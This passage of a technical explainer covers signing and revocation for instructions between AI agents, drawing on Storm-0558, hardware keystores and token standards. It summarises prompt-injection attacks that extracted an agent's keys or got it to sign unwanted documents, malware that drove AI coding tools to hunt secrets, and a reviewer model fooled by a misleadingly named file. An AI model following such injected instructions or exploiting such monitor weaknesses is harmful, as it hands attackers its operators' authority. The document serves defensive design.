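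With JWTs, an agent with a new token can keep working for five minutes after the issuer fails. Long chains of agents can stop sooner because each token exchange needs the issuer. With central signing, work stops at the next message after the signer fails. AWS recommends using its Key Management Service in a way that requires the service for both signing and verifying.

"Nothing" in the table refers only to checking the signature. Recipients that share a replay store need it in every arrangement. If the control plane assigns tasks, agents can't start new work without it, even if they pin each other's keys.

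Direct pinning seems to offer the best availability because instructions don't need to go through a central service, but that also means no central service checks them against policy. A company has to decide whether its agents should stop or keep working unsupervised when the control plane fails, and stopping is probably better for production deployments.

### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to sign their own tokens, which let them read the email of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attack is described in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US public-private panel that investigated major cyber incidents. The Board attributes it to Storm-0558, a group that investigators judged to be affiliated with the Chinese state. The hackers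 got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to that process, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

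The consumer key should never have given access to government mailboxes, because Microsoft signed tokens for work accounts with different keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and work accounts at one address, for programs that served both. It told developers in its documentation to check that the key matched the type of account, but its software library checked the signature without making this check. When the mail system switched to the shared address in 2022, its developers assumed that the library made all the necessary checks. From then on, the mail system accepted tokens for work accounts that were signed with the consumer key.

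The missing check was step 4 of the nine, which ties the key to the issuer. Without it, the stolen key exposed not only consumer accounts but, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security team noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day a rule the team had written raised several alerts. The rule relied on a log of opened emails, which the department had only because it paid for a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected ordinary stolen passwords or devices, and did not establish until 26 June that someone was signing tokens outside its identity system.

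A forger with the issuer's key signs tokens on their own computer, so the forgeries leave no trace in the issuer's records, but they can appear in the recipients' records. If the deployment agent logs the `jti` (unique identifier) of every token it accepts, the company can compare that log with the issuer's list of signed tokens. Any identifier that appears only in the deployment agent's log points to a forgery.

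Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the most probable source was a crash dump (a copy of a failed program's memory) that had moved from the protected signing network to a less protected one in 2021. Microsoft corrected the post in March 2024 because it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thought the most likely explanation was that the key had left the signing environment through operational errors and that the hackers had reached it through an engineer's account. The Board said Microsoft had already told it about the inaccuracy in November 2023. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

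The same group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 with a stolen bearer token. Microsoft told the Board that the hackers had compromised the device of an engineer at a company it later bought, captured an authentication token, and replayed it to log in as that engineer. Microsoft believes this intrusion led to the theft of the key but has produced no specific evidence of a link.

Microsoft has since updated its libraries to check which accounts a key may sign for. According to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), it also moved the keys for consumer and work accounts into hardware security modules, which create and use keys without releasing them, and automated their replacement. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the consumer signing service now runs on confidential virtual machines, which protect the contents of memory. A later Microsoft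 progress page states that about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID have also moved to confidential virtual machines. When Microsoft announced the plan, it said the purpose was to keep keys safe even if an attacker compromises the programs around them.

The library update fixes a proven flaw, and the hardware protects against key theft, though how the key was stolen is still unknown. Both seem worth doing, but better key storage can't make up for a missing check. Mollema's 2025 attack on Entra ID used a genuine actor token, so it didn't need a stolen key.

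### Separate keys for separate zones

If a company divides a hundred agents into five equal trust zones and follows AWS's advice to give each zone separate keys, someone who steals one zone's control-plane key can give orders to only 20 agents. AWS places this measure at the third of its five maturity levels for multi-agent systems and warns against running all agents in a single zone, where a problem with one agent can spread to the rest.

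Microsoft's consumer and work accounts were two such zones with separate keys. The separation failed because the mail system had access to both sets of public keys and didn't distinguish between them. Pinning makes this mistake harder to make. If the production deployment agent has only the production control plane's public key, it can't accept an order signed by the staging control plane, even if its developers forgot to check which control plane signed it.

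Some messages have to cross zones. For example, the production agent may need test results from staging, so its operators also install the staging key. They should then record that this key may sign only test results. The private keys need to be stored on separate servers, since an attacker who breaks into a server that holds all five zones' keys gets all five.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

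Unlike an issuer, the planning agent reads untrusted text all day, which exposes its key. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must never have access to credentials covers this key and any others the agent needs for its tools and services. The IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted their draft by September 2026 and is continuing it under another name, but it is not yet a standard.

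Keeping the key out of the model's context doesn't protect it from a tool that can read files under the agent's account. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reports that instructions hidden in one email extracted private keys from the agent framework OpenClaw in under five minutes.

An attacker may not need the company's own agent to be running a task. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which tampered versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code started AI coding tools it found on those machines and used them to search for secrets.

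A safer arrangement puts the key in a separate signing program with its own account. The planning agent passes that program a recipient, a task and an instruction. The signing program checks them against policy, adds the sender, time and identifier itself, and returns the signed envelope. If the agent could choose the time, an attacker who controlled it for ten minutes could collect envelopes dated next week and use them after losing access.

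A software password vault keeps the key out of files but, as Sambrook and Sovio point out, passes the key to a running program when the program needs it. Anyone who can copy that program's memory then has the key.

### Keys in hardware

A hardware keystore creates the private key inside a device and never releases it. The device may be a hardware security module in a data centre or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The signing program holds only a handle, a number that refers to the key. It sends the device the handle and the data to be signed, and gets back a signature. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this storage where available but don't require it.

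An attacker who copies a signing key can use it from anywhere until the company replaces it. If the key is kept in a hardware device, the attacker has to request each signature from the device, and can't get any more once the company shuts them out. Every request also goes through one place, where the company can record or limit it.

But the device signs whatever arrives through a valid session. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and the planning agent's model responds by asking to sign "deploy build 401 to production". The device receives a handle and some bytes, as it would for a genuine request, and has no information about what Maria wanted. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

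Sambrook and Sovio built a system to measure the problem. They gave agents access to a keystore and fed them documents containing malicious instructions based on AgentDojo, a published set of attacks. They tested three language models, each in 48 runs with the system's checks off and 48 with them on.

In 108 of the 144 unprotected runs, the attacker wanted a signature on something the user hadn't requested. The keystore was in use in all of these runs, but 18 of the attacks succeeded. In the other 36 runs, the attacker wanted the key itself. Eight of those attacks succeeded when the key was in an ordinary file, and none succeeded with the keystore because there was no file to read.

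The full system blocked all 144 attacks. To block unwanted signatures, the operator's software recorded the SHA-256 hash of the document to sign before the agent read anything. Ordinary code then refused to sign any document with a different hash, without having to judge the text. For the deployment, the control plane could likewise record the hash of "deploy build 418 to staging" before the planning agent opened its first web page.

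That works only when someone knows the text beforehand. When nobody does, the system asks a person to approve the request. A second language model also compares the request with the user's original words, but it was easy to fool. When the user had asked for `contract.txt`, the model stopped every attempt to sign `appendix_b.txt` instead, but it stopped none of 60 attempts when the attackers' file was named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. Sambrook and Sovio report this as a central finding and don't rely on the second model for protection.

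The zeros in the results are weaker evidence for human approval than they appear. In the attack tests, no person answered, so each request timed out and the system refused it. In the tests with legitimate requests, the software approved each one automatically. These runs show that the system waits for an answer, but they don't show that a busy engineer would notice a bad request.

Most of the work ran on SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. The system passed its integration tests on a real TPM, but Sambrook and Sovio did not repeat the attacks there. They argue that the attacks would succeed at the same rate because the checks run before the device is involved. This argument is reasonable for attacks that seek unwanted signatures. They exclude physical attacks on the device and a compromised operating system.

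The system is too slow for some uses. A signature took about 10 milliseconds with SoftHSM and 350 with the TPM, but more than a second when the second model reviewed the request. That model could handle fewer than one request per second. Sambrook and Sovio intend the system for occasional, valuable signatures, such as those on software releases, and not for signing a token for every request. It would suit approving a production deployment better than signing a stream of status messages.

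Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would apply similar ideas to logging in to services, but it is only a design, with no full implementation or measurements. A separate program would hold one hardware key for each combination of agent and service. It would take the service's address from the live TLS connection, so the model could not direct a signature to an attacker's site. A person would use a passkey to sign a "mandate" that lists the permitted services and actions and an expiry time.

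The program also has to identify which process is requesting a signature, and Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't attest this. The program would sign only for processes it had started itself, but malware with administrator rights could defeat that software check. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked the Nx attack because there would have been no credentials on disk to collect. That follows if every service had adopted the design, and Ganesan calls such judgments qualitative.

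### Requiring more than one signer

For high-risk actions, Ganesan's design adds a person's signature to the agent's. If the planning agent asked to deploy to production, Maria would see a description of that one action on her phone, and her passkey would sign a hash of it. Text that misled the planning agent would also have to mislead Maria. She might still approve without reading, and Ganesan acknowledges this danger, as do Sambrook and Sovio.

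A second signer can also protect against theft of the control plane's key. In the simplest version, the deployment agent pins two public keys and requires a valid signature for each. A thief then has to steal both private keys, which are preferably kept on machines that different teams run.

Two parties can also produce one ordinary signature together. In Ed25519, the secret number a can be the sum of two shares, a₁ and a₂, which the parties keep on separate machines. Each also chooses its own one-time secret, r₁ or r₂. They combine the public points r₁B and r₂B into R, compute k as before, and each contributes a partial result:

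S = (r₁ + ka₁) + (r₂ + ka₂) = r + ka

Two machines can sign a token jointly, each using its own share of the private key, so that neither ever holds the whole key. The recipient verifies the signature against a single pinned public key and needs no new code. Practical protocols add a step to stop one party from choosing its secret after seeing the other's public point. Other versions let any two of three parties sign, so that one failed machine doesn't stop all work.

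The second signer is useful only if it checks each request independently. If it signs everything the control plane sends, an attacker who takes over the control plane gets both signatures without stealing the second key. For the request "deploy build 418 to production", the second signer could look up build 418 in test records that the control plane can't edit, and refuse to sign if the build hasn't passed.

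## How quickly can access be withdrawn or a key replaced?

Suppose the company finds out at 10:00 that an attacker has taken over the planning agent. Every recipient should stop obeying that agent, and the rest of the system can carry on. If the attacker has instead stolen the control plane's private key, cutting off one agent doesn't help, because the attacker can sign in any agent's name. Every recipient then has to stop trusting the key it relies on to authenticate all its messages.

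Withdrawing access and replacing a key can take very different amounts of time, though people often call both revocation. The table assumes that tokens and envelopes last 300 seconds, and that recipients tolerate 60 seconds of clock difference and use a downloaded key set or signed key list for up to an hour.

| Arrangement | Cutting off the planning agent | Replacing the key that all recipients trust |
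|---|---|---|
| Per-task token | Immediate for new tokens; up to 360 seconds for those already issued | Up to an hour after the issuer removes the key from its published set |
| Envelope, central signing | Immediate for new messages; up to 360 seconds for those already signed | When the slowest recipient has updated |
| Envelope, signed key list | When each recipient has the new list, or when the old list expires | When the slowest recipient has updated |
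| Envelope, directly pinned peers | When the slowest recipient has deleted the agent's key | No shared key to replace |

These delays begin only when somebody notices the theft and acts. In the Storm-0558 case, eleven days passed between the State Department's first suspicion and Microsoft's finding that someone was signing tokens outside its systems.

### How long a stolen token works

A token issued at 10:00:00 expires at 10:05:00, and the deployment agent tolerates another minute. A thief can therefore use it for at most

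300 + 60 = 360 seconds

after issue, as the recipient's clock measures it. (If that clock runs a minute behind the issuer's, the real limit is 420 seconds.) Someone who copies the token two minutes after issue has four minutes left. The limit holds even if nobody ever notices the theft, which is the main advantage of expiry over revocation.

Token expiry alone doesn't stop a thief who has the planning agent's private key, because they can request a new token whenever one expires. Once the issuer refuses further requests, the thief's last token expires within 360 seconds.

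A thief who has the issuer's private key can sign new tokens at any time, with any dates that recipients will accept. These tokens will work until recipients drop the matching public key. If the issuer removes that key from its published set at 10:00, a deployment agent that downloaded the set at 09:59 and caches it for an hour may accept the thief's tokens until 10:59.

Recipients can learn of key changes sooner by downloading the key set more often. With a hundred recipients, shortening the cache from an hour to five minutes raises downloads from 100 to 1,200 an hour, which is still very little traffic. But if the key-set address is unavailable for more than five minutes, recipients have to stop verifying messages or rely on an expired copy.

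Genuine traffic may also help remove a stolen key. A token signed with the issuer's new key has an unfamiliar `kid`, which prompts the recipient to download the key set again. If the recipient's code replaces the stored set instead of adding to it, this download removes the stolen key. The company could trigger the download by sending every recipient such a token as soon as it changes keys.

### Cutting off an agent that sends envelopes

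Under central signing, the control plane signs every message the planning agent sends, so it can cut the agent off by no longer signing its messages. Envelopes that were waiting in a queue at 10:00 remain valid until they expire. To block those, the control plane can send recipients a signed list of message identifiers to reject, which recipients can delete after six minutes.

Replacing the control plane's own key is slower. Suppose 97 of 100 agents install the new public key within ten minutes, two do so when they restart overnight, and one has lost its connection to the configuration service. That last agent will obey orders forged with the old key until somebody finds and fixes it. An agent that is switched off is not at risk until it restarts, but it must then install the new key before it handles any messages.

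When agents sign for themselves, the 300-second lifetime doesn't limit someone who steals an agent's key, because the thief can sign new envelopes with the current time. To withdraw the planning agent's access, the control plane publishes a new version of the signed key list without that agent. An attacker who can block the new version may keep recipients on the old one until it expires. A shorter lifetime for the list would help, but it would also shorten the longest control-plane outage that agents can work through. A company that reduces the lifetime from an hour to five minutes gives up much of the benefit of letting agents sign for themselves.

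If agents pin each other's keys directly, up to 99 recipients have to delete the planning agent's key, and any that the operators miss will continue to trust it.

### Revoking a token before it expires

Six minutes is a long time for software. At one tool call a second, a thief could make 360 calls. A company can shorten the window in several ways, each of which gives recipients something more to depend on:

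| Method | When revocation takes effect | Cost | If the recipient can't get the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the issuer about each token | At the next request | A question for every request | It has to refuse the request or accept the token unchecked |
| Download a status list every minute | Within about one to two minutes | A small download every minute | It refuses tokens once the list has expired |
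| Receive pushed events | Within seconds, if all goes well | A delivery system that reaches every recipient | It accepts the token until expiry |

Revoking a token at the issuer does not automatically stop recipients from accepting it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that a client sends to tell the issuer it no longer needs a token. But a deployment agent that verifies JWTs by itself has no reason to contact the issuer, so it keeps accepting the revoked token. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that revoking such tokens immediately requires an additional exchange between issuer and recipient, which they do not standardize. They suggest short token lifetimes as an alternative.

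The cancellation request is more useful for refresh tokens, the longer-lived credentials that a client exchanges for new access tokens. Once cancelled, a refresh token can't be exchanged for more. Only the client that received a token can cancel it this way, so the request is useful for clearing out unneeded tokens but is not a defence against theft.

With introspection, the recipient asks. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, also known as RFC 7662, has the deployment agent send the token to the issuer, which replies with `active` set to true or false. If the answer is false, the issuer should not explain why. (Kasselman and colleagues point out that "introspection" means nearly the opposite of asking somebody else.)

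Introspection can also expose tokens forged with a stolen issuer key if the issuer looks up each token in a record of those it has issued. Richer allows an issuer to answer instead by parsing the token and checking its signature, but a forged token would pass that test.

If recipients check with the issuer whether each message's token has been revoked, 200 messages a second require 200 checks a second. Recipients may store the results, but if they keep a result for 30 seconds, a revoked token can work for up to another 30 seconds. Storing results doesn't reduce the number of checks when each token is used for only one request. It helps most with tokens that agents use repeatedly, but those are also the tokens an attacker would gain from stealing.

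### Status lists

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) replaces separate queries about each token with one list that all verifiers can download. The issuer gives each token a number and publishes a signed list with one bit per token, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. The token includes its number and the list's address in a `status` claim. If the token for build 418 is number 48,213, the deployment agent checks it by downloading the list and reading bit 48,213. The issuer can't tell from the download which token the agent is checking.

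The lists compress to a small size when few tokens are revoked. According to Looker and colleagues, a list for a million tokens takes 13.7 kilobytes if 1% are revoked, whereas a list of the revoked tokens' 128-bit identifiers takes about 158 kilobytes. A company that issues 200 five-minute tokens a second has at most 72,000 in use at once, including the extra minute of clock tolerance. A list with 100,000 entries would cover them and take 1.4 kilobytes if 1% were revoked.

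The delay depends on how recipients time their downloads. Suppose the issuer publishes a new revocation list every 60 seconds and revokes a token just after publishing one, so the revocation appears in the next list a minute later. A recipient that downloads the old list just before the new one is published, and keeps every copy for 60 seconds, won't receive the revocation until nearly 120 seconds after it was made. If recipients instead count the 60 seconds from when the issuer signed the list, the delay falls to about 60 seconds, but they all request the new list at once.

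A status list may not be worth the trouble for a five-minute token. It makes more sense for credentials that last hours or days, such as the hour-long identity tokens in AWS's preview. Status lists also don't protect against theft of the issuer's key, because the thief can give a forged token the number of any valid one.

By November 2026 the IETF had approved the specification and its editors were preparing it for publication.

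### Pushed events and an incomplete revocation

An issuer can also notify recipients as soon as access is withdrawn. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework specifies how to deliver these notices, and a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as "session revoked". Kasselman and colleagues require a recipient to stop using a stored token or decision after a notice has withdrawn it.

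A revocation notice can arrive at the right company and still not reach the program that has to act on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, reproduced this failure on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an identity server, sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it to four gateways that controlled access to tools. The researchers blocked only the path between the second receiver and its gateways.

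Both receivers acknowledged the notice and saved it, so the revocation looked delivered from Keycloak's side. The researchers then made 225 tool calls with the revoked authority. The first receiver's gateways refused all 113 calls sent to them, while the second receiver's gateways allowed all 112, each of which wrote a file or a database row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a second set of machines. After the researchers removed the block and the remaining gateways confirmed the revocation, no further calls got through.

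The experiment shows that the sender can't tell a complete revocation from a half-complete one by looking at the receivers' acknowledgements. Just under half of the calls succeeded, but that share follows from how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often notices fail to arrive in real systems.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a language-model agent that chose its own steps in ten file and database tasks. They revoked its access after its first tool call. When notice of the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice got only as far as the receivers, the gateways allowed 344 later calls, and 145 changes went through. The agent presumably made fewer calls in the first case because it gave up after being refused.

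The proposed remedy is to call a revocation complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases finds no new changes during a set period. This can't cover unlisted gateways, so short token lifetimes are a useful backstop: a gateway that misses the notice will still refuse a five-minute token within 360 seconds.

### Relying on expiry or checking every time

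Two designs named AIP handle revocation differently. The one in the paper *AIP* (2026) relies on tokens that last less than an hour and leaves revocation to a second version. The other uses five-minute tokens, and a proxy in front of the tools checks a revocation list on every call. Its operators can revoke one token, one session or a whole agent. Each token also contains a hash of the current policy, so changing the policy invalidates every token at once.

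In the second project, revocation is immediate only if the proxy has an up-to-date list of revoked agents. The documentation describes revocation as immediate without this condition, but the registry meant to publish the list was still under development.

In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) argue that an online check is usually worth the delay because agents nearly always have a network connection, though they offer no measurements. Their argument is persuasive for payments and production deployments, but a five-minute expiry is probably enough for a token that permits one staging deployment.

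Delegation makes revocation harder. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the problem "largely unsolved" for tokens that one agent can restrict and pass to the next without contacting the issuer. If a user withdraws a planning agent's authority, a database agent three delegations down the chain may hold a token that still passes verification.

Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that each token refer to the one it was derived from, so that the recipient can check every token in the chain. Revoking one token then disables all the tokens derived from it, but the recipient has to make four checks for a chain of four tokens. They also consider a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set of valid tokens. Each token comes with a proof that it belongs to the set, and the proof fails after the issuer removes the token. Looker and colleagues judge that accumulators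 don't yet scale well enough and note that nobody has standardized them for this use.

Disabling everything further down the chain can also cut off agents that still have valid permission. The database agent might have permission from Maria through the planning agent and from another manager through a maintenance agent. *VERA* (2026) withdraws a single delegation and keeps an agent active if it has another valid source of authority. Removing either manager's delegation leaves the database agent active, but removing both should disable it. If both are withdrawn at once, software that works out each withdrawal separately and combines the results would wrongly leave the agent running.

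*Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes limiting how many times an agent may use a credential, since a fast agent can do a lot before any time limit takes effect. A token that permits only one deployment limits the harm even if revocation is late. Copies of the same recipient must share the count, as they must share a replay store.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

When a token expires, it can no longer be used to start a task, but any task it has already started keeps running. Suppose that at 10:04 the deployment agent accepts an instruction to move 30 servers to build 418, one every four minutes, and to schedule a database clean-up for two the next morning. At 10:30 the company discovers that an attacker wrote the instruction. The token has already expired, but the server moves will continue for another hour and a half, and the clean-up is still scheduled.

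Cancelling a task and revoking its token may not stop all of its work. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that does both and sees the process exit, while a worker elsewhere can still act on a message that a queue had already accepted from the task. Cancellation in both A2A and MCP is a request that the other side tries to honour, and a successful reply doesn't prove that all the work has stopped.

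Checking the authority again just before each change is more reliable. The deployment agent could ask the control plane whether release-2291 is still approved before deploying to each server, and the database agent could do the same at two in the morning. Zhu and Wang call a barrier at this point a fence. In their protocol, a central record first marks the authority as ended, which prevents anyone from deriving new permissions from it. Each service that can make changes then installs a fence against that authority and accounts for the work it had already accepted.

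The protocol also tracks messages in transit. One service may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct even though work remains, so the coordinator matches every message sent with a record of its receipt. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout does not change it to a success.

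Zhu and Wang tested the idea without any real outside services. An action scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only ended the authority centrally. Fences blocked it, including after a restart. The test doesn't show whether commercial services would offer such fences. If a service offers neither a fence nor a reliable report, the result is indeterminate.

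A six-hour task that renews its token every four minutes uses 90 tokens. If the issuer renews for any agent that proves its identity, the short lifetime does little to limit the task's access. The issuer should check at each renewal that the task is still open.

Stopping an agent partway through a job can also cause problems. If the deployment agent halts after updating 7 of the 30 servers, staging runs two builds at once, and somebody has to decide whether to finish the deployment or undo it.

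### Replacing a pinned key without stopping work

For a planned replacement, operators can avoid an interruption by having recipients accept two keys for a while:

1. Operators create a new key pair and install the new public key at every recipient beside the old one.
2. Each recipient starts accepting signatures from either key and reports that it has done so.
3. When all recipients have reported, the control plane switches to signing with the new key.
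4. After the last envelope with an old signature has expired, operators remove the old public key everywhere.

Recipients will reject genuine orders if the control plane switches to the new key before they have it, and they will reject messages still waiting in a queue if operators remove the old key too early. With envelopes that last five minutes and a minute of clock tolerance, waiting six minutes after the switch before removing the old key is enough. Step 4 is easy to forget because everything works without it, but until it is done, anyone with the old private key can still give orders.

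Replacing keys regularly makes the procedure safer and avoids leaving an old key in service, which Microsoft failed to do before Storm-0558. A sample configuration in the second AIP's documentation replaces signing keys every seven days. A company that did this would find a broken step before it had to replace a key in an emergency.

If the old key has been stolen, recipients that accept both the old and new keys will also accept the thief's orders. The company can remove the old key immediately, but recipients that don't have the new one will then refuse all orders. It can avoid this choice by installing a spare public key on every recipient at the outset and keeping the private half offline. The control plane can then start signing with the spare within minutes, and recipients only have to delete the stolen key. Each recipient will still accept the thief's orders until it deletes that key.

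### Who may announce a new key

Distributing the new key in a message signed with the old one is unsafe if a thief has the old private key. Recipients can already verify messages signed with that key, so the thief can send a replacement notice naming a key of their own. Recipients that obey it will reject the control plane's genuine messages, including any correction, and the company would have to restore each machine some other way.

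The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for protecting software updates, handles key replacement with separate root keys. The owners use these mainly to sign a numbered file that lists the keys in everyday use. They keep the root keys offline, and clients can require signatures from several of them, such as any two of three. To replace the root keys, the owners must sign a new version of the file with enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. A client that has missed several versions checks them in order.

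In the deployment, recipients would pin the root public keys and get the control plane's current key from the file. Three people in different offices might each hold one root private key. If someone stole the control plane's signing key, two of the three would sign version 8 of the file, which would contain a new key. The thief couldn't issue a rival version, because recipients wouldn't accept the stolen key's signature on the file.

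An attacker could still try to keep version 8 from reaching some recipients. TUF's files have expiry dates, and another key, kept online, signs frequent, short-lived statements of which files are current. The company could have a separate server sign an hourly statement of the latest version number. A recipient without a recent statement would stop accepting orders. Someone who stole that server's key could hide a new version but couldn't authorize a new key.

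Even with root keys, operators have to install a trust anchor on every recipient by hand. If attackers obtain two of the three root keys, or the company loses two, someone must replace the trust anchor on every recipient. The risk is much smaller than with an everyday key, because people might use the root keys only a few times a year.

Per-task tokens already have a similar separation between signing tokens and publishing keys. Recipients accept new keys only from the issuer's web address, over TLS, so a thief who has only the issuer's signing key can forge tokens but can't replace the published key set.

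### Key pinning on the web

Browsers once supported a form of pinning for websites but later dropped it. RFC 7469, from 2015, let a site tell a visitor's browser which public keys to accept from it for a stated period. Many certificate authorities can vouch for any website, so a mistake by one of them could give an impostor a signed certificate. A browser with a pin for the site would refuse that certificate, even though a recognized authority had signed it.

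If a site lost its pinned keys, returning visitors' browsers would refuse to connect until the pin expired, and the site had no way to make them forget it sooner. The standard therefore required at least one backup key, but a site could lose or mishandle that too. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also pin their own keys and leave the real owner locked out. Few sites adopted pinning. Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would drop this form of pinning and removed it in 2019. Firefox followed in 2020.

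A company that runs all its own agents can replace a pinned key much more easily than those websites could, because it knows which recipients have the key and can update them through its deployment tools without a signature from the old key. It can also test a new key on one agent first. Chrome itself kept some pins for Google's own sites. Its developers build these pins into the browser and can change them with an update.

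The comparison fits better when the agents run outside the company's control. Suppose a vendor sells the deployment agent with the vendor's control-plane key pinned in the image, and customers install it on their own servers. Some customers will not update for years, and the vendor can't reach their agents any more easily than a website could reach its visitors' browsers. The vendor should therefore include a spare key or a set of root keys in the image before the first copy ships.

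## Can the two patterns be combined, and what have tests found?

A company can combine signed tokens with signed messages. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the planning agent's public key in the token, and the planning agent signs each request with the matching private key. Engineers call this signature proof of possession. The issuer still decides what the agent may do, and the token still expires after five minutes, but a thief who copies the token can't use it without the private key. The signature also catches a change from "deploy build 418" to "deploy build 419" if the agent signs the part of the request that contains the build number.

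### A token that names a key

For the staging deployment, the combination takes six steps:

1. When the planning agent starts, its signing program creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. The agent asks the issuer for a token for the staging deployment. It signs part of this request with its private key, so the issuer knows that the agent holds the key.
3. The issuer checks its policy and writes the token as before, with one more claim. This claim, `cnf` (for "confirmation"), contains a SHA-256 fingerprint of the agent's public key.
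4. The agent writes the instruction. It then signs a short description of the request, called the proof, and sends the token, the proof and the instruction together.
5. The deployment agent verifies the token with the issuer's public key. It then verifies the proof with the planning agent's public key, and checks that this key matches the fingerprint in the token.
6. It compares the proof with the request that arrived, and rejects any proof it has seen before.

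The planning agent's public key often travels with the proof. An attacker who sent their own key instead would be caught, because its fingerprint would not match the one in the token, and changing the fingerprint in the token would invalidate the issuer's signature. Code that verifies the proof but skips the fingerprint comparison would accept any key.

Proof of possession doesn't help if someone steals the issuer's private key, because the thief can sign tokens that contain the fingerprint of their own key. The deployment agent can guard against this by also requiring the fingerprint to match the planning agent's entry on a key list signed by the control plane. The thief would then need a false entry on that list as well. This helps only if the issuer and the control plane are separate services.

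### What the agent signs

Several methods produce the proof in step 4, including two from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group.

| Method | What the agent's signature covers | Does it cover the body? | Effect of changing 418 to 419 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | The HTTP method, the address without its query, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token | No | The deployment agent notices nothing |
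| WIMSE Proof Token | The audience, the expiry time, a unique identifier, a hash of the agent's identity token and, optionally, hashes of other tokens | No | The deployment agent notices only if one of those tokens names the build |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The parts of the request that the sender chooses | Yes, if the sender includes a digest of it | The digest or the signature fails |
| Signed envelope containing the token | Every field of the envelope | Yes | The signature fails |

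DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an extension of OAuth that the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023. The proof is a small JWT that the planning agent signs itself:

`{"jti": "e1c5-77b0", "htm": "POST", "htu": "https://deploy.example.com/tasks", "iat": 1796637600, "ath": "<hash of the token>"}`

The `htm` field holds the HTTP method and the `htu` field holds the address. If an attacker redirected the request to the payments team's deployment agent, that agent would see that the address in the proof wasn't its own and refuse the request. But no field depends on the body, so an attacker at the gateway can change 418 to 419 and leave both signatures valid.

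DPoP requires a fresh proof for each request, so that attacker can only alter requests the planning agent actually sends, provided the deployment agent rejects any `jti` it has already seen. With a bearer token, they could write new instructions until the token expired. The deployment agent can also give the planning agent a random value to include in its next proof, which stops an attacker from collecting proofs dated in advance.

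DPoP's designers left the message body out of the signed proof to keep the method simple, and they considered TLS enough protection for the body in many systems. TLS doesn't protect the body inside a gateway that ends one connection and opens another. DPoP allows extra fields in the proof, so a company could add a hash of the body, but every recipient would then need code to check it.

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discussed DPoP in a post about AI agents. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese trade-press report, the post describes DPoP as a way to reduce the risk that someone else uses a stolen token. That is DPoP's purpose, which doesn't include protecting the instruction.

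A WIMSE Proof Token is also a JWT that the agent signs. It accompanies a Workload Identity Token, in which an issuer ties the agent's name to its public key. Kasselman and colleagues describe the proof as binding the agent's authentication to a specific message context, such as an HTTP request. None of the fields they list depends on the request body, so the change to 419 again goes unnoticed. A developer could easily miss this, because the description can be read as including the body.

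The optional hashes of other tokens offer a way around this. Suppose the request also carries a transaction token with "build 418" among its parameters, and the planning agent's proof includes a hash of that token. An attacker can't replace it with a transaction token for another build, because the hash wouldn't match. The deployment agent then compares the build number in the transaction token with the one in the tool call and finds the alteration. As with `authorization_details`, this works only if somebody knows the build number when the issuer signs. NIST's post, as @IT summarizes it, names both methods for giving agents narrow permissions.

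### Signing the body of a web request

HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421, published in 2024) let the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. For build 418, the planning agent could sign this text:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": deploy.example.com
"@request-target": /tasks
"authorization": Bearer <the token>
"content-digest": sha-256=:<hash of the body>:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@request-target" "authorization" "content-digest");created=1796637600;expires=1796637660;keyid="planning-agent-1"
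```

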